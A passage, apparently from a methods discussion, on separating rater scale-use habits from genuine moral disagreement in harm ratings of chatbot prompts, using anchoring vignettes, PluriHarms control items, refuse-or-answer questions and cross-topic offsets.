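| Relaxed | 10 | 60 | 46 | 72% of the way from mild to serious |
| Strict by habit | 34 | 84 | 70 | 72% of the way from mild to serious |
| Strict by conviction | 10 | 60 | 70 | Worse than the serious case |

The two strict raters both gave the prompt a 70, but only one of them considers it worse than the relaxed rater does.

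The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for everything else, and that everyone perceives the vignettes alike. The second assumption is reasonable when a vignette describes someone who can't climb a flight of stairs, but doubtful for harm, where the vignettes themselves call for moral judgment. Someone who sincerely finds all three cases worse than other people do would also give 34, 84 and 70, and the analyst would wrongly attribute those ratings to the person's habits in using the scale.

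Choosing cases that nobody disputes only partly solves this problem. PluriHarms included three clearly harmless and three clearly harmful prompts to check the quality of the ratings, and their average ratings were 6.6 and 92.0 respectively. These prompts could serve as vignettes, but they lie near the ends of the scale, which the instructions had already fixed. Two raters can agree about both ends and still differ in how they use the middle, where most of the difficult prompts are.

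Asking raters whether the chatbot should refuse each prompt, as well as how harmful it is, directly tests whether a high average reflects habit or opinion. A rater who gives high harm ratings but would refuse the same prompts as everyone else probably just tends to use high numbers, while one who would refuse more prompts probably has a stricter opinion. Some people tend to say yes, so half the questions should instead ask whether the chatbot should answer. Anyone who says yes to both versions is agreeing out of habit.

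Researchers can also compare a person's offset across topics. A habit should raise all ratings by about the same amount, while values usually affect some topics more than others. In PluriHarms, political views, race and sexual orientation changed how much weight people gave to harm to children, which fits an explanation based on values, but the effects were tiny, with no coefficient above 0.04 in standardised units. A constant offset could also reflect values, because a person can sincerely believe that chatbots should be more cautious about everything.
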